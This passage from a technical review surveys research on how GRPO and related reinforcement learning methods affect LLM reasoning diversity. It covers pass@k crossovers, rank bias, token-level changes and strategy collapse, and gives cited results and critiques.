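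A larger run on 11,000 theorems gave a smaller advantage. The combined recipe reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the original model and 87.5% for the version DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The error bars of the two trained models overlap, so the 1.3-point gap may be noise. DeepSeek's version also scored higher than the original model, so GRPO does not always reduce the number of theorems solved at 128 attempts.

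*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that a rank-based penalty promotes only variety and can harm correctness. Its method changes the rewards for correct answers to increase variety and the rewards for wrong answers to increase accuracy. This method outperformed the rank penalty at every $k$ tested.

### Is the optimiser at fault?

He and colleagues conclude that rank bias probably comes from the optimiser rather than the GRPO objective. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20% adds as much to the objective as raising a common proof's by 20%, and it takes less probability from other outputs.

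The argument is right about where the objective's maximum is, but gradient steps don't necessarily take the shortest path there. Even plain gradient descent favours likely tokens, because a token's average logit change is proportional to its probability.

That factor cannot be the whole explanation either, because it arises from rare options being seldom sampled, and He and colleagues tracked proofs that the model had sampled. If each proof is treated as a single option, drawing a correct proof once raises its logit by the same amount however unlikely the proof was. Rank bias would then require common choices to recur across theorems, so that hundreds of updates on other theorems outweigh the one update that favoured the rare proof.

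Experiments have not settled how much the optimiser contributes to the suppression of rare answers. He and colleagues reproduced rank bias in a two-layer network choosing among 128 actions, but did not report comparing optimisers. In the classifier experiments of Fan and colleagues, momentum and AdamW typically made collapse worse. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that GRPO with plain stochastic gradient descent matched or beat AdamW on pass@1 and pass@10, but pass@10 is a weak measure of whether rare answers survive. A direct test would repeat the ranking measurement with several optimisers on the same data.

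### When the original model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, had already found such crossovers across six reinforcement learning algorithms. Trained models had higher pass rates at small $k$, but their original models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The paper concluded that training makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls this the amplification view and warns that pass rates at large $k$ are an imperfect measure of what a model can reach.

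Many of these crossovers may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same samples, so chance results on a few problems may make one curve dip below another at many points. Yang's test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some $k$ and significantly behind at a larger one. The curves for four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used crossed visibly on Yang's 1,000 problems, at values of $k$ between 25 and 74. Three failed the test, and the fourth passed only before a correction for multiple comparisons.

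A test that detects no loss is only weak evidence that nothing was lost. For one of the other models, Yang estimates that testing 1,000 problems with 256 samples each would detect a loss of the expected size only about a fifth of the time. Adding problems raises the chance of detecting a loss more than drawing more samples per problem does.

The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover. Original models tend to write longer answers than trained ones, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. With DeepScaleR-1.5B, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the original model's answers and 12% of the trained model's. There was no crossover at that limit. A crossover appeared at 16,000 tokens but was not statistically supported, while the crossover at 32,000 tokens was.

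Yang then tested four models at the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. The changes below are in percentage points relative to each original model.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
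| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Public models differ in training data and method as well as size, so the table does not show that larger models are safe. For a cleaner comparison, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 100 updates in each of four GRPO runs. The runs used 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per group, and the fourth had a weaker KL penalty. On 3,000 new problems, all four trained models fell behind the original at about 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems, but each confidence interval included zero. The test supported a crossover only for the run with groups of eight.

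A fifth copy, fine-tuned on 1,405 reference solutions, stayed ahead of the original throughout and led by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. Unlike the GRPO runs, it had the advantage of learning from solutions that the original model had not written.

### Does longer training widen or narrow the range?

ProRL argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon, and that prolonged training on varied tasks lets a model find new solutions. In October 2025, Yao and colleagues tried to reconcile the two positions by proposing that training has two stages. It first strengthens familiar good tokens, then shifts probability to rarer ones if those earn higher rewards. In their account, a model's range, as measured by pass@k, expands when the probability of a correct option rises above about $1/k$.

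Yang's results do not support this for competition mathematics, where ProRL still did worse at 128 attempts. Yao and colleagues also propose training only on answers with below-average rewards. They report that this achieves competitive accuracy and preserves most of the original model's diversity, but YSS and colleagues saw penalty-only training collapse.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about training length. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The final figure matches their results for REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient that keeps rewarding answers even when the whole group is correct.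 GRPO gives no reward signal in that case, but it lost solutions too. Its pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on the 2025 AIME, a loss of two problems out of 30.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved during training, mostly early on, but more went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and could then solve it in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything.

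Their most informative experiment restricted updates to problems with a particular number of correct rollouts out of eight. Training only on problems with no correct rollout raised pass@256 above the original model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates tended to lower it. Every update in a group without a correct rollout is a penalty, so penalties do not always destroy rare solutions. The result also fits the average update, in which penalising a dominant wrong token makes its alternatives more likely.

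The proposed remedy gives each problem a weight that falls steeply as its number of correct rollouts rises. Combined with smaller rewards for correct answers, it matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's. In a related method, stopping training after five passes also recovered much of the loss.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little help from a teacher on problems near the edge of its ability, where all the rollouts in a group often fail. Once some rollouts succeed, training can continue with ordinary rewards. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than standard training, though the teacher supplied part of the new reasoning.

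Tool-use tasks can show the reverse of the usual crossover. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the original model led slightly on one class of these tasks with a single attempt, 36% to 34%, but the trained model led 81% to 77% with 64 attempts.

### Problems lost to a repeated wrong answer

Training affects problems of equal difficulty unevenly, which average curves don't show. Yang gives the example of two 2024 AIME problems that the original model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

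Of the 1,060 competition problems, ProRL lost 33 that the original model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and gained 11 that the original model had never solved. Some of the losses must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem in one of every 128 attempts on average will still fail 128 times in a row 37% of the time. But in a separate evaluation of ProRL, Yang sampled 4,352 answers to each of 22 lost problems and found no correct answers for 13 of them.

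Over 99% of the answers to the lost problems ended normally, so the length limit did not cause the failures. In the 32,000-token tests, the models gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their attempts at these problems, compared with about a third on similar problems they could still solve. In half the cases, that wrong answer was already the original model's most common mistake.

Pass@k on a problem depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so it cannot fall when one correct answer displaces another. It falls when probability moves from correct answers to a wrong one, perhaps because the reasoning behind the wrong answer works on other problems. Such a loss would have to spread from one problem to another through shared parameters.

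Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the original model and let it continue. ProRL never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and did so only 17% of the time from the first 4,096. If training had only suppressed one rare token near the start, supplying that token should have restored the solution. On these problems, ProRL seems to favour the wrong answer throughout the solution. The solutions a model loses when its pass@k curve falls were therefore not necessarily lost because GRPO suppressed rare tokens.

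### Which tokens change

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one using DAPO and the other using the more conservative SimpleRL recipe. At each position in the trained models' own answers, they measured the difference between the original and trained models' next-token distributions. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The average difference was largest near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end.

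These few changes account for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues generated answers to the 2024 AIME with the original model, but substituted the SimpleRL model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. About 38 substitutions per answer, or 4% of tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the original model's returned accuracy to 8%. DAPO's larger gains took more substitutions, 280 in one direction and 173 in the other.

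Training seldom promoted rare tokens. At positions with a large change, the DAPO model's new top-ranked token had been among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these new top-ranked tokens had started with a probability below 0.01, and almost none had in the SimpleRL model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training promoted more tokens from very low probabilities with DAPO's raised clipping limit than with the ordinary one, which is consistent with the evidence on clipping.

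The measurements are less informative about which tokens training suppressed. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 and its only rival's falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The rival has become a hundred times rarer, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that Meng and colleagues use, is only about 0.003, well below their threshold of 0.1 for a large change. They also left the least likely tokens out of most of these calculations and looked only at contexts that the trained model still reaches, so they would miss any solution that it no longer starts.

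The entropy results suggest that training under the ordinary clipping limit narrows distributions mostly where the original model was uncertain. Most of the large changes were at those positions, and the trained model was much more certain there. Under the raised limit, training also changed some positions where the original model had been confident, and left entropy higher.

*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) converted the network's state after each layer into next-token probabilities. Entropy was high in the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the final layer typically gave its top token more than 90% of the probability. But language models in general show this pattern, so it is not by itself a sign of GRPO.

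Their comparison of sampling temperatures is more relevant. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. This increased the chance of a correct answer within 16 attempts for older models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but not for the Thinking version, which had further reinforcement learning. The two versions may differ in other ways. Yue and colleagues also raised a trained model's temperature, until its entropy matched the original model's, and this narrowed the gap in pass@k but did not close it. Changing the temperature does not change how the tokens rank by probability, so it cannot undo training that has made a wrong token more likely than a right one.

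### Variety among correct answers

Two models that are right equally often have the same pass@k, even if one always writes the same correct solution and the other writes ten different ones. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* how large a difference in variety pass@k can miss. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems with GRPO and with rejection fine-tuning, which samples eight answers and trains on the shortest correct one. A second rejection run added a KL penalty. They measured variety as the share of three-word sequences that were distinct among a model's correct answers to a problem.

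| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.4% | 96.9% | 0.436 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 57.1% | 97.2% | 0.512 |
| Rejection fine-tuning with KL penalty | 57.4% | 96.7% | 0.509 |

GRPO's correct answers were about 15% less varied, but the three methods had indistinguishable pass@32 scores. GRPO's answers were longer, which gives phrases more chances to repeat, but the gap was still 14% after every answer was cut to the same number of words. GRPO also had about 10% more correct answers to compare, but even if those extra answers had contained no new phrases, they would have lowered its diversity score by only about 10%.

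The comparison alone does not show whether GRPO reduced variety or rejection fine-tuning increased it. Entropy suggests that both happened, since it fell during GRPO training and rose during the other two runs. The variety scores come from only two runs of each method, and different phrases can express the same mathematics.

Counting different final answers is even less informative. In Yang's experiments, the average number per problem fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4 after GRPO. Most of these problems have one right answer, so the count fell mainly because the model gave fewer different wrong answers.

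Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, tried to measure and increase the number of solution methods directly. When enough rollouts on a problem are correct, they stop applying GRPO to it. Instead, they show the model one of its own solutions and ask it for a different one. A larger language model judges whether each new solution is sound and distinct, and they then train the original model on the best alternative together with a familiar solution.

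They trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 hard MATH problems. After training, Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the correct solutions by method. On MATH, it found 0.25 more methods per problem with the new training than with GRPO. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, it found 0.10 more for a version that switched to the new training only after 5,000 steps of GRPO. These differences are small and depend on one model's judgement of what counts as a separate method.

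The extra variety came with lower pass@1. After 6,000 steps, pass@1 on MATH was 55.5% with ROAM-GRPO from the start and 69.7% with GRPO. The delayed version reached the highest pass@16 on Omni-MATH, 46.0% compared with GRPO's best of 41.3%, a difference of 19 problems out of 400. But Duan and Thomson compared the best checkpoint of each run, and the delayed version's score fluctuated afterwards. ROAM-GRPO also received feedback on its reasoning from the judge, and GRPO did not.

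### Strategy collapse

In some long runs, accuracy itself collapses. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (not the group that developed Lp-Reg), attribute this to the loss of distinct ways of solving a problem. They group answers into a strategy if rewarding one makes the others more likely and if they respond alike to updates on other answers. The strength of the interaction is

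$$K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_j)$$

for two answers $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$. To first order, rewarding one answer raises the log-probability of the other if $K_{ij}$ is positive and lowers it if $K_{ij}$ is negative.

The definition refers only to gradients, but it roughly matches what people mean by a method. Among correct MATH-500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pairs that used the same method had clearly positive interactions, while pairs that used different methods had weak or negative ones. This is evidence that rewarding one written answer can strengthen a whole method through shared parameters, even though that exact answer will never recur.

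Huang and colleagues then prove that, under assumptions about step size and answer length, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also derive the minimum number of usable strategies, across all problems, that a model needs for a given accuracy. They conclude that training eventually leaves the model with fewer strategies than this minimum, and accuracy drops.

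The second step is less convincing. A model with one reliable method for each problem could score perfectly, so concentration alone doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The minimum also includes an unspecified constant, so it is hard to tell when a real model has crossed that minimum.

According to another theorem, a KL penalty cannot prevent concentration if the gap in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's strength. Two equally good strategies do not meet this condition, and the optimum under the penalty keeps them in their original proportions.

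As a warning signal, Huang and colleagues compare the logit gradients $v_i$ of the answers in a group:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\lVert\sum_i v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

This index is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and rises as they align. In the GRPO run, it passed an alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy collapsed. The index measures alignment, not how many correct methods remain, so an early alarm shows that the answers are becoming more alike but does not show that useful solutions have already been lost.

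Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to generate several methods for each training problem and adds a term that keeps any one method from dominating the others. It stayed stable on the 2026 AIME, while all the baselines eventually collapsed. Across five benchmarks, it gained up to 13.4 points with Qwen models and 11.5 with Phi. The generated methods add outside knowledge, so the gains do not come only from preserving strategies the model already had.
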